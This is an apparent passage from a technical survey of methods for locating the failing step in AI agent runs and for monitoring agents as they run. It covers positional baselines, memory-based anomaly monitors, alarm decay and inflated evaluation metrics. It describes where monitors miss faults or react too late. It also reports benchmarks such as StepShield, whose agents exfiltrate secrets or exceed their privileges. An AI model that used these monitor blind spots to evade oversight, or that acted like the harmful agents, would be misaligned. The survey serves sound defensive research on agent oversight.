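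Some of these runs are too short to be much of a test of any method. Fourteen of the 34 Llama 8B airline failures have only one step, so any answer is right. On the other 20, always-last is right 16 times. Thirteen of the 110 retail failures also have only one step, and the activation method was right on exactly 13 retail runs. It was therefore probably wrong on all 97 longer runs, where random guessing would be right about 21 times.

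### Labels at the give-up point

Always-last does well mainly because of how Naagarajan and Streif set the labels. They first apply the correct changes to a fresh database to get the target state. Then they replay the agent's actions and check after each one whether the correct changes could still produce that state. If an action makes this impossible, the replay has confirmed a decisive step. Otherwise, they label by convention the point where the agent gave up, which is either the hand-off to a human or the last step that used a tool.

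Of the 66 confirmed cases among 596 failures mentioned in the first section, 56 were among the 154 airline failures and 10 were among the 442 retail failures. The table above comes from an earlier set of runs, where replay confirmed a step in 39 of 257 failures. For the great majority of failures, the label therefore records where the agent stopped.

When Naagarajan and Streif scored the positional rules on only the 38 confirmed cases, the best rule was right 44% of the time. A random guess was right 43% of the time, because the runs are short. On average, the confirmed step came 42% of the way through the run. These cases are enough to show that always-last has lost its large advantage, but too few to rank other methods.

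The convention does not always favour the final step. Naagarajan and Streif attribute always-last's low score on the Qwen runs to harmful actions, which account for 15 of the 47 failures. But the rule was wrong on 40 of the 47, so at least 25 of its errors were on runs labelled at the give-up point. The agent may have kept writing messages after its last tool call, which would place the label before the final step.

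A judge that looks for the original mistake often disagrees with a give-up label. On the 32 longer failures of the 70B Llama agent, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the label only 6 times. Naagarajan and Streif then told another judge, a Mistral model, to name the give-up point when the agent had stopped short. Its accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.85 on the 8B airline runs and from 0.05 to 0.31 on the 70B runs. Most of its apparent errors on the 8B runs had come from looking for a different step from the one the label marked.

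Replay tests whether the goal is still attainable, but an agent may have no realistic chance of reaching an attainable goal. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* instead estimates the agent's chance of success by restarting it from intermediate states of failed coding runs. Four language-model judges labelled the first mistake in these runs. The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the labelled steps, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Labels made by reading a run can therefore miss the cause even without a give-up convention.

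### Benchmarks where position earns less

The expert labels in Who&When fall earlier in the run. The best positional rule for the 126 runs by automatically generated teams of agents is to always name the first step, which is right 16% of the time. For the 58 runs by a hand-crafted system, the best rule is to always name the last step, which is right 12% of the time.

Naagarajan and Streif compared these rules with ten published results, six of which beat the best rule by more than chance would explain. More recently, *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported exact-step accuracy on the same two groups of runs, so its scores belong in the same table. In its system, a language model describes how the task should be solved before reading the intermediate steps. The system then traces which steps depend on which and assesses whether correcting a suspect step would recover the right answer.

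| Method | Generated teams (126 runs) | Hand-crafted system (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Best positional rule | 0.159 | 0.121 |
| Best method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.254 | 0.086 |
| CORRECT | 0.381 | 0.172 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 0.373–0.429 | 0.207 |
| RAFFLES | 0.516 | 0.276 |
| CHIEF | – | 0.293 |
| FALAT, best model | 0.460 | 0.291 |

The gains over the positional rule are large on the generated teams. AgenTracer scores higher when it is given the correct answer to the task, but it beats the rule without it too. FALAT beats the rule by 30 points, and by 22 with the weakest of its three language models.

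The hand-crafted results are less certain. CHIEF's lead of 17 points has a 95% interval from 2 to 31 points, and FALAT's almost identical score would have a similar one. When Rafi and colleagues ran CHIEF with three other language models, its accuracy was between 0.103 and 0.170, close to the always-last baseline's. This does not refute the original score, which came from a different model, but CHIEF's advantage over guessing from position seems to depend heavily on the model.

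*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.9% to 52.7% accuracy on Who&When for a system that also traces dependencies between steps. These figures pool all 184 runs, so neither column of the table is a fair comparison. Using the better positional rule for each group would name the failing step in 20 + 7 = 27 of the 184 runs, or 15%, which is far below DeFA's overall accuracy. DeFA's accuracy falls to 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps, for which there is no matching positional score.

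Deng and colleagues also report a score of 80.3% for DeFA on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose creators insert an error at one step of each run. Position predicts the failing step much better on this benchmark. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a rule that names the last or second-to-last step, whichever works better for the agent system. It was right on 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs. We can't compare this figure directly with DeFA's score, because Deng and colleagues chose their 300 runs partly by where the error fell.

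Some scores also use a looser standard. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a score of 73.8% on the generated teams, but it counts an answer as correct if it names the labeled step or any of the three steps before it. Those runs have at most ten steps, so a fair comparison would give a positional rule the same allowance.

ProcessBench consists of written solutions to mathematics problems, with the first wrong step labeled. It contains no agent runs, but it is a useful check on whether a method that works still shows a gain after the correction. Across its four groups of problems, the best positional rule scores between 0.16 and 0.23 and a random guess between 0.14 and 0.21. Naagarajan and Streif asked two language models to find the error in 200 solutions from each group. The models' accuracy ranged from 0.275 to 0.520, which was 9 to 33 points above the best positional rule. Only six of the 30 pairings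 of method and dataset that Naagarajan and Streif tested themselves passed the correction for multiple tests, all of them on ProcessBench.

Language models can also do badly on tasks where positional rules are weak. On TRAIL, a set of 143 long agent runs, the best rules were right on 10% of the information-retrieval runs and 3% of the coding runs. GPT-4o came within two steps of the label in 18% of runs but never named the exact step. Four in five of these runs contain more than one labelled error, so choosing one as the target is somewhat arbitrary.

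### What a positive gain shows

A positive lift shows that a method beats the three rules on those labels. Naagarajan and Streif also argue that only a method that reads the run can have a positive lift, but their appendix contains a counterexample. Always naming the second step is right on 26.0% of the generated-team runs, compared with 14.2% for the best of the three rules when they choose and score that rule on separate halves of the data. Naming the second step therefore has a lift of 12 points without reading the run, and it slightly outperforms the best result of Zhang and colleagues, which is 25.4%. The specialised systems still score well above it.

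The choice of fixed step matters on other data too. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones, Xu and Gao found that always naming the fourth turn was right on 42 of 163 failures. Always naming the last turn was right on 16, and always naming the first was right on none. A learned method can pick up such patterns from its training labels, and some methods have position built in. StepFinder's scoring component, for example, includes a prior over positions, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

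A method that reads the run may still find the failing step without checking whether the step was wrong. The clearest example is ALFAgent, a text-game agent in Who&When Pro. The last-or-second-to-last rule is right on only 2 of its 311 runs, so almost any method would have a large positive lift. Xu and Gao found all 311 errors with a word-frequency classifier that scored each step without seeing the task or the other steps. A rule that names the last step with any written reasoning found 310. The benchmark's creators insert an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and in these runs the agent's later steps contain no reasoning.

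Xu and Gao then trained two small language models on the ALFAgent labels. Both found at least 99.7% of the errors in runs held out from training, but they relied heavily on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text and left the error unchanged, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 2.3% or less and the larger one's to between 64% and 69%. GPT-4.1's accuracy, without such training, fell only from 59% to 55%.

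Inserted errors may also be unusually easy to locate. *VERSE* (2026), which re-ran coding agents to check each diagnosis, found that reading a run identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step. DeFA showed the opposite pattern on Who&When Pro, naming the step in 80.3% of runs but the kind of error in only 41.0%. This comparison is loose because the difficulty of naming the kind of error depends on which categories are used.

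A method with zero or negative lift can still draw on information from the run and be useful alongside the rule. On 168 video-agent runs from Who&When Pro, always naming the final step was right 123 times and GPT-4.1 was right 111 times, a lift of −7 points. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, but it missed 39 of the 123 errors at the final step. A developer could check the final step first and use GPT-4.1's answer if that step is sound.

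## When memory of earlier steps helps

Steps 4 and 6 of the refund run are identical in every recorded number. A monitor that scores each step on its own gives both the same score, although a third failed attempt is more worrying than a first. To tell them apart, a monitor has to keep information from earlier steps, such as a count of errors, an average of the steps so far, or the internal state of a recurrent network. But evidence takes several steps to build up, so a monitor with memory may react too late in a short run.

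### Mahalanobis distance

A common memoryless score is the Mahalanobis distance between a step and the average healthy step. The distance-from-the-mean score in the first section treats each column separately, while Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how columns vary together:

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here *x* is the row of numbers for one step and μ is the average row in healthy runs. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each column varies and how strongly each pair of columns moves together. For two columns rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with values *a* and *b* and correlation *r*, the formula becomes

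D² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose latency and output length have a correlation of 0.8, because longer messages take longer to write. A step that is two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An equally slow step with an output two standard deviations shorter than average has a distance of 6.3, because slow steps with short outputs are rare. The simpler score would be 2 for both steps.

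Dubey also tests a variant called Δ-Mahalanobis, whose name suggests that it scores the change from one step to the next. For a single column with an average change of zero, such a score would be |x_t − x_{t−1}| / *s*, where *s* is the typical size of a change in healthy runs, which is persistence with a fitted scale. However, Dubey gives no formula and calls the variant memoryless, even though computing a change requires the previous step's value. The variant's results are therefore only tentative evidence about persistence.

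### An echo-state network against Δ-Mahalanobis

Dubey's main monitor has two forms of memory. One is CUSUM, which adds up small excesses of surprise. The other is the state of the echo-state network, a list of numbers *h* that the network updates at each step:

h_t = (1 − α) h_{t−1} + α tanh(W h_{t−1} + V x_t)

*W* and *V* are fixed tables of random numbers, and tanh maps each value to between −1 and 1. The new state keeps a share 1 − α of the old one and mixes in the current step, so traces of earlier steps fade gradually. A fitted linear layer then forecasts the next step from h_t and x_t. If that layer gave h_t zero weight and copied x_t, the forecast would be plain persistence.

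The study, from August 2026, covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the introduction, Dubey says 770 runs used real tools, but later says all 2,823 did. To measure detection, Dubey injected faults such as loops, cascading tool errors and corrupted tool results at known steps.

| AUROC | Echo-state network | Δ-Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
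| Average over eight datasets | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Short research tasks, 7B model | 0.777 | 0.848 |
| Short research tasks, 3B model | 0.556 | 0.665 |
| ATBench (safe and unsafe runs) | 0.779 | 0.457 |

The two monitors are almost equal on average, but each does much better than the other on some datasets. Dubey also combined their scores in a logistic regression trained on labelled failures. The combination averaged 0.826, but on seven of the eight datasets it did no better than the stronger monitor for that dataset. It is mainly useful to an operator who doesn't know which monitor suits the agent.

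### Steps after the fault

Dubey attributes the differences to the network needing time to accumulate evidence. In 1,002 runs with injected faults, the network detected 645 faults and the Mahalanobis baseline detected 429. The network detected a larger share of faults than the baseline by 0.09 when at most three steps followed the fault, 0.14 with four to eight steps, and 0.40 with nine or more.

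The network thus leads in detection even when few steps follow the fault, but it has the lower AUROC on the datasets of short runs. Both can be true because detection depends on a single threshold, while AUROC covers all thresholds. Dubey also notes that the short-run datasets have the fewest healthy runs for calibration.

On AFTraj, which other researchers built, the network did better when more steps followed the fault. It ranked the 1,882 runs fairly well (AUROC 0.745), but at a 5% false-alarm budget it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about what random flagging would achieve. Most failed runs ended within three steps of the fault, and the network caught none of those. Only 53 of the 771 failures had at least nine steps after the fault. The network caught about 27 of these, and the Mahalanobis baseline caught about 9.

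The number of remaining steps may not be the whole cause, because it depends on the type of fault. In one of Dubey's live tests, looping runs lasted 30 steps until Dubey added a circuit breaker that ends them at step 10, whereas other faults can end a run quickly. Some of the network's lead in long runs may therefore come from being good at catching loops. However, a comparison between two models supports Dubey's explanation. At the same false-alarm budget, the monitor caught 38% of faults in Gemini runs and 57% in matching Qwen runs. The median number of steps after the fault was 4 for Gemini and 8 for Qwen. When Dubey compared runs with similar numbers of remaining steps, the rates were 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen.

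On ATBench, Δ-Mahalanobis fell slightly below chance while the network scored 0.779. Run length probably doesn't explain the network's score. A classifier that Cho and colleagues fitted to run length and the variety of actions on the same benchmark scored only 0.555, although Dubey used just the 604 of 1,000 runs that had at least four steps. The network caught 51% of the unsafe runs where the agent exceeded its privileges, but only 4% of those where it gave inaccurate information. ATBench doesn't mark the step where a run became unsafe, so this result can't show whether the network needed time to detect the unsafe behavior.

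### Alarm rules, columns and calibration

Dubey attributes most of the network's advantage to the alarm rule, the set of separate running sums described in the first section. When Dubey gave the same rule to a GRU, a recurrent network with fully trained connections, the GRU overtook the echo-state network. The echo-state network's random connections therefore save compute but are not essential. The alarm rule also complicates the comparison with Δ-Mahalanobis. If that baseline was memoryless, it had no running sums, so the echo-state network's lead over it reflects both the network's memory and the better alarm rule.

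Dubey tested the alarm rule on simulated data, writing the columns directly instead of running an agent. The study's most prominent figures came from the same simulator, with 71% of failures detected at a 5% budget and an AUROC of 0.872. Dubey's 3 August abstract attributed those figures to the 2,823 agent runs. In the full paper, Dubey bases no claim about real deployments on the simulator.

Memory doesn't help if the recorded columns contain no trace of the fault. Dubey corrupted the format of tool results in 58 runs. The memoryless baseline caught 7% of these faults and the network caught 14%. Dubey then added nine columns about the content of tool results, such as whether a result was validly formatted and matched the query. A memoryless score on those columns raised detection to 90%. Slow changes in an agent's goal remained hard to catch, and every monitor based on surprise at single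 steps missed them.

The monitor also needs calibrating for each deployment. As the first section described, a monitor calibrated on Qwen flagged most healthy Llama runs. Its AUROC on Llama was 0.527, which rose to 0.885 after Dubey recalibrated it on Llama runs. Changing a model's settings can also cause false alarms. At a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs even though Dubey had calibrated it on runs at that temperature.

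### Fixed checks with exact memory

Dubey then compared the monitor with a few fixed checks, using tasks in which the agent had to report a total. One check recomputes the total from the tool results. A second, the coverage check, confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Both use an exact record of results and calls as memory instead of a learned summary. A third check needs no memory and tests whether each result has a form that the tool can return.

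| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks without the coverage check | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Checks with the coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Learned monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in these same runs, which favours the checks. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the coverage check, and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Zero false alarms in 127 healthy runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. The checks also caught all 110 failures of a Llama agent without adjustment, although the monitor had not transferred to Llama. However, a developer has to know what a correct run requires to write such checks, which is easier for invoices than for open-ended research.

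An even simpler check tests only whether the last step is empty or an unfinished tool call. In 30 runs without injected faults, it caught all seven cases in which the agent silently stopped, with no false alarms. The learned monitors caught only one of three runs with invented counts, and they ranked the failures in this set below healthy runs more often than above them. These numbers are small, but the failures arose naturally and may differ from injected ones.

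Dubey also used the checks to repair runs. When a check failed, the program returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step, told it which one had failed, and let it continue. This repaired 45% of 55 failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again from the same step.

### Whether the order of steps matters

A monitor can record what has happened without recording the order. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two forms of memory in a much larger study of 62,227 runs from four benchmarks. Its monitor is trained on labelled successes and failures, so the results don't apply directly to one-class monitors like Dubey's. The *PrefixGuard* monitor converts each step into word frequencies, assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 learned event types, and feeds the events to a GRU. After every step, the GRU estimates the probability that the run will fail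 within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon.

Huang and colleagues compared the GRU with a network that receives only the current event. They also tested a GRU that receives the full word frequencies, and a network that receives only the average of those frequencies over all steps so far. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the share of positive cases.

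| Benchmark and horizon | Current event only | GRU on events | GRU on full text | Average of full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 3 steps | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| WebArena, 9 steps | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.831 |
| τ²-bench, 3 steps | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.760 | 0.745 |
| τ²-bench, 15 steps | 0.678 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.773 |
| SkillsBench, 3 steps | 0.604 | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.530 |
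| SkillsBench, 32 steps | 0.759 | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.837 |
| TerminalBench, 3 steps | 0.481 | 0.558 | 0.580 | 0.547 |
| TerminalBench, 37 steps | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.762 |

Memory of earlier events usually helped. The GRU on events beat the network given only the current event in 21 of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. The benefit may be larger than this comparison shows, because the record of a single step can include some earlier messages. However, Huang and colleagues learned the event types jointly with a GRU, which may favour the GRU.

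The order of steps mattered less. Huang and colleagues' main monitor, the GRU on events, beat the unordered average in only 9 of 24 combinations. Part of its disadvantage comes from reducing each step to an event type. When the GRU received the full text, as the average did, it was ahead in 11 of 24 combinations, including all four with a three-step horizon. The average gives the latest step no special weight and discards the number of steps, and both pieces of information probably help predict that a run is about to end. For failures further ahead, the average was often as good as the GRU or better.

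The average may partly capture the task itself. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, and TerminalBench has nearly 390 runs for each of its 89 tasks. A model could learn which tasks usually fail and recognise them from their wording. Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on new tasks.

Memory can also be very compact. Huang and colleagues replaced the GRU with automata that had between 5 and 32 states on average, which retained 90.9% of its AUPRC. On τ²-bench, they added a handwritten rule that the agent must read data between any two changes to it. In one state of the automaton, the estimated probability of failure within three steps was 9.8% when the agent had followed the rule and could make another change without breaking it, and 30.8% when it had broken the rule. Adding the rule raised the automaton's AUPRC from 0.457 to 0.510.

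### Sequence models trained only on successes

Huang and colleagues also tested three older detectors from software logs, trained only on successful runs. One is DeepLog, the next-event predictor mentioned earlier. LogBERT hides some events and predicts them from the others. The PCA detector uses only how many times each event has occurred, not the order of events. The table gives AUPRC for a three-step horizon. The labelled LSTM, another recurrent network, learns from both successes and failures but receives only tool names and status codes.

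| Benchmark | Random ranking | LogBERT | DeepLog | PCA | Labelled LSTM | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.298 | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.440 | 0.483 | 0.836 |
| τ²-bench | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.303 | 0.427 | 0.618 | 0.699 |
| SkillsBench | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.136 | 0.246 | 0.468 | 0.591 |
| TerminalBench | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.489 | 0.556 |

Among detectors trained only on successes, PCA, which uses unordered counts, beat both sequence models, DeepLog and LogBERT, in all 24 combinations. The scoring may have hurt the sequence models, because Huang and colleagues averaged the surprise over all steps so far, which dilutes a sudden problem late in a run.

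PrefixGuard's large lead over these detectors is weak evidence that memory helps, because PrefixGuard also has labelled failures and the text of each step. The labelled LSTM shows how much labels alone can add. PrefixGuard's lead over the LSTM probably comes largely from the text, though Huang and colleagues trained the LSTM for only three passes through the data and PrefixGuard for 24.

The detectors also differed in how early they raised alarms. With thresholds set for 10% false alarms, PCA caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it raised the alarm. Averaged over horizons, PrefixGuard caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark, with 15% to 39% of the run remaining.

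### How far back to look

Cho and colleagues measured how well the last few transitions of a run separate successes from failures. They used 2,000 coding runs from SWE-agent and 500 from SWE-smith, which contains synthetic software bugs.

| Last transitions used | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on SWE-agent | 0.693 | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| AUROC on SWE-smith | 0.540 | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.590 |

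A longer window helped a lot on SWE-agent, but on SWE-smith even a ten-transition window did only slightly better than chance. These windows come from the end of the run, so they include how the agent finished. In a separate SWE-agent classifier, the strongest sign of success was that the agent had submitted its work. An operator can't use that information during the run, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a monitor would give early warning.

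The benefit of a longer window is surprising because, as the first section showed, one step of memory provides most of the gain in next-step forecasts. When Cho and colleagues based their anomaly features on two previous symbols instead of one, average AUROC across datasets fell by 0.021. But information that doesn't help predict the next step can still help detect failure. For example, the next step may be no harder to predict after three failed refund attempts than after two, but the longer loop is a stronger sign of failure.

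Loops may explain part of the result on SWE-agent. Failed runs contained 54.8 loops on average, compared with 25.3 in successful runs, though the failed runs were also longer. Counting steps without regard to order worked about as well as counting pairs of neighbouring steps. A classifier based on single-symbol frequencies scored 0.694 on held-out SWE-agent runs, and one based on pairs scored 0.698. On SWE-smith, both scored 0.708. As in Huang and colleagues' study, a summary of the agent's steps was useful even without their order.

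### Tool entropy against internal states

Entropy is another unordered summary. It measures how evenly an agent spreads its steps over its tools:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of steps that use tool *i*. An agent that uses a single tool has an entropy of 0. The refund run, with one FIND, two ORDERs, two TALKs and three REFUNDs, has an entropy of 1.9 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four symbols.

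*No Better Than Behavioral* (2026) tests whether a model's internal states give an earlier warning of aimless behaviour than tool entropy. It uses 99 coding runs by the open model Qwen3.6-27B, of which 20 were aimless. Early in the aimless runs, the internal state tended to change less from turn to turn. The size of this change is a persistence score computed on internal states, where a low score is the warning sign. At the most promising layer, this score predicted aimless runs with an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.688 for tool entropy over the first ten steps.

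The difference of 0.008 has a 95% interval from −0.170 to 0.211. The study had only 20 aimless runs, so the internal signal could be much better or much worse than tool entropy. Access to internal states brought no clear benefit here, though it might still help with other kinds of failure, such as the omissions in SILENT-Bench. The internal signal was also a poor alarm, catching at most 3 of the 20 aimless runs at a 5% false-alarm rate. A behavioural detector that waited until later in the run scored 0.888, which suggests that more history helped, though waiting also delayed the warning.

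### Memory that fades with time

A monitor also needs a rule for discounting old evidence. CUSUM subtracts a fixed amount from its score at every step, but other monitors reduce the score according to elapsed time, for example by halving it every few minutes. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows that time-based decay can make an alarm depend more on the agent's speed than on its behaviour.

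Modgil replayed 20 coding runs with artificial gaps between the actions. The monitor kept a "frustration" score that rose after events such as errors and decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds. It raised an alarm at every action where the score was at least 0.7.

| Gap between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 |
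| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The score reached the threshold and stayed there when gaps were short, but with long gaps it faded before enough evidence could accumulate. Modgil found the same pattern with a much simpler score that adds 0.15 for each error. With a gap of 60 seconds, 76% of the old score remains at the next action, so even if every action failed, the score could rise only to 0.15 / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.62, and would never reach 0.7.

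Twenty runs are enough to demonstrate this effect, although 20 aimless runs were too few for the comparison with tool entropy. Modgil replayed the same runs at every speed, and the monitor went from raising an alarm in all of them to raising an alarm in none. The sample is much too small to show how often real deployments have this problem, since Modgil measured only 65 gaps, with a median of 1.5 seconds, from five runs of a small, fast model. Waits for human approval could produce gaps of a minute or more, but Modgil did not measure any. The study also did not test whether the alarms identified failed runs.

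A CUSUM that counted actions instead of seconds gave identical alarms at every speed, but it fired about 26 times per run, in runs of 25 to 59 actions. Modgil had set the amount subtracted at each step to 0.10, while the share of actions with errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.64, so in most runs the sum kept growing. Even when counting actions, the developer has to set the subtraction above the error rate of healthy runs. Modgil reduced repeated alarms from the frustration monitor by making it fire only when its score crossed the threshold, and requiring the score to fall below 0.5 before it could fire again. With this change, it raised at most three alarms per run.

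## Metrics that reward guessing, and fairer ones

When actions followed each other quickly, Modgil's original frustration monitor raised a median of 18 alarms per run. With that many alarms, some will coincide with a real fault by chance. Several common metrics give nearly full credit for these chance hits, so a program that guesses can score as well as one that detects faults.

### Point adjustment

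An abnormal stretch of sensor data can last for hundreds of readings, but a single alarm is often enough to bring in an engineer. Point adjustment therefore treats every step in an abnormal stretch as flagged if the detector flags any of them. The evaluator then computes precision, recall and F1 over all steps.

Suppose a log has 10,000 steps, including eight abnormal stretches of 60 steps each, and a program flags 5% of the steps at random. On average, it flags 24 of the 480 abnormal steps and 476 of the 9,520 normal ones. The probability that it flags none of the 60 steps in a given stretch is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. It therefore flags at least one step in about 95% of the stretches, and point adjustment counts all 60 steps in each of those stretches as correctly flagged.

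| | Unadjusted | Point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 24 | 458 |
| False flags | 476 | 476 |
| Missed abnormal steps | 456 | 22 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

A detector that flagged every step of four stretches, and so found half of the faults with no false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.67, with or without the adjustment. The random program scores nearly as high when it flags 5% of steps, and slightly higher, at 0.69, when it flags 3%. Random flagging scores even higher when the stretches are longer. If the 480 abnormal steps formed two stretches of 240, randomly flagging 1% of steps would give an F1 of about 0.85.

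*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that random scores could match the leading detectors under point adjustment. Without the adjustment, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods, so the inflated metric was not the only reason to doubt those methods.

The rule is flawed because it counts one lucky flag as 60 correct ones but a false flag only once. When one warning per fault is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score, which computes recall over faults and precision over unadjusted steps. The random program would score 0.09 on this metric.

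Point adjustment is still in use. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports point-adjusted F1 at the best threshold, although it acknowledges the inflation. It adds a stricter version that gives credit only if the first alarm comes within five steps of the fault's start. In the example, the random program would meet this condition for 23% of the stretches, and its F1 would fall to 0.20. Park and Kang dropped point adjustment.

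### Range-based metrics

Scoring each step separately has a drawback too, because it counts an alarm one step before the labelled start of a fault as false, even though people often disagree about where a fault begins. Range-based metrics score whole stretches and may allow for small errors in timing, but their scores depend on their settings. *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a poor detector has a recall of 1.0 because the metric rewards any overlap with a labelled stretch.

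Many recent papers use VUS-PR, the measure on which Berghaus and PaAno did well. *LEAP* (2026) and *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) both make it their main metric. The evaluator places a buffer of *w* steps on each side of every labelled stretch. An alarm in the buffer earns partial credit, which falls from 1 at the edge of the stretch to 0.71 at the far end of the buffer. The evaluator then computes the area under the precision–recall curve over all thresholds, and averages it over buffer widths from 0 to *W*:

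VUS-PR = (1/(*W* + 1)) × Σ AUC-PR(*w*)

A VUS-PR score doesn't depend on a single threshold or buffer width, but it does depend on the maximum width *W*. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) used random numbers as anomaly scores on the TSB-AD benchmark. The average VUS-PR rose from 0.03 without buffers to 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 steps, because random alarms are more likely to fall within a wider buffer and receive credit.

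For each anomaly and detector, their alternative, AutoVUS, uses the buffer width at which the detector gains most over a random one. This correction follows the same principle as the skill formula in the first section. Under AutoVUS, random numbers score 0.04. In one example, one detector responded only near the three anomalies, while another varied throughout the series and raised a false alarm. VUS-PR gave them similar scores, 0.689 and 0.608, while AutoVUS gave them 0.605 and 0.261.

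### The best of many guesses

A metric that gives one random guess a low score may still give a high score when a researcher makes many guesses and reports the best. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this on the 250 series of the UCR archive. For each series, Lyu generated 41 sets of anomaly scores without using the data. These included random noise, random walks and regular spikes. The table shows how often the best of the 41 scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors.

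| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (credit for being close in time) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Point-wise AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Point adjustment only if at least half the stretch is flagged | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

AUROC is easy to inflate here because each series contains only one anomaly. The anomaly's steps are adjacent, so a smooth random score tends to rank them all high or all low, and some attempts get a high AUROC by luck. A precision-based metric is harder to inflate because abnormal steps make up only 0.34% of a typical series, and a random ranking has about that precision. This protection is weaker on the Numenta benchmark, where anomalies are more common. There, the best of 41 attempts reached the 90% mark under VUS-PR on 25% of series.

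The same problem can arise with agents when a test set has few failed or few successful runs. If a developer tries forty versions of a monitor on such a set and reports the best AUROC, part of that score is luck. Lyu recommends disclosing the number of attempts.

### Alarms before anything has gone wrong

Agent evaluations often have one label per run and count a failed run as detected if the monitor raises an alarm at any step. This is similar to point adjustment, with the whole run treated as the abnormal stretch. An alarm can then count as a detection even if it came before the fault.

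In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful and 100 clean runs, each 20 steps long, the agent in every harmful run first breaks a rule at step 11. A program that flags each step with 10% probability will raise at least one alarm in 88% of runs in each group, for an F1 of 0.64. But in 65 of the harmful runs, the first alarm comes before the agent breaks a rule. If the evaluator counts those alarms as false, only 23 correct detections remain and F1 falls to 0.16.

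Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, designed a benchmark around this problem. Its runs show coding agents that either complete a task faithfully or depart from it harmfully, for example by sending secrets to an outside server. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the runs, with instructions about the step at which a harmful run should go wrong, so the benchmark records when each violation begins. Its main measure is the early intervention rate:

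early intervention rate = detected harmful runs with *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + 3 / all detected harmful runs

Here *r* is the step where the violation begins and *d* is the step of the first alarm. An alarm before *r* earns no credit. The table covers 108 harmful and 108 clean runs from incident templates that the developers had not used before. The fifth column is the early intervention rate times recall, which is the share of all harmful runs that the monitor caught in time.

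| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Caught in time | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.20 | −5.0 |
| 23 types of constraint | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −5.3 |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.85 | −0.4 |
| Patterns first, judge if unsure | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −2.7 |

The pattern monitor catches 86% of harmful runs by the usual count, but only 20% at the right time. Its first alarm comes an average of five steps before the violation, because its patterns also match harmless code.

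Felicia and colleagues say this timing is indistinguishable from random timing, which they give a rate of 0.24. That figure is doubtful. In a 13-step run where the violation begins at step 7, a step drawn at random from the whole run has a 31% chance of falling in the four-step window. Under their published formula, which counts only steps from step 7 onwards, the chance is 57%. A higher chance level would make the pattern monitor look worse, so the criticism of it still holds.

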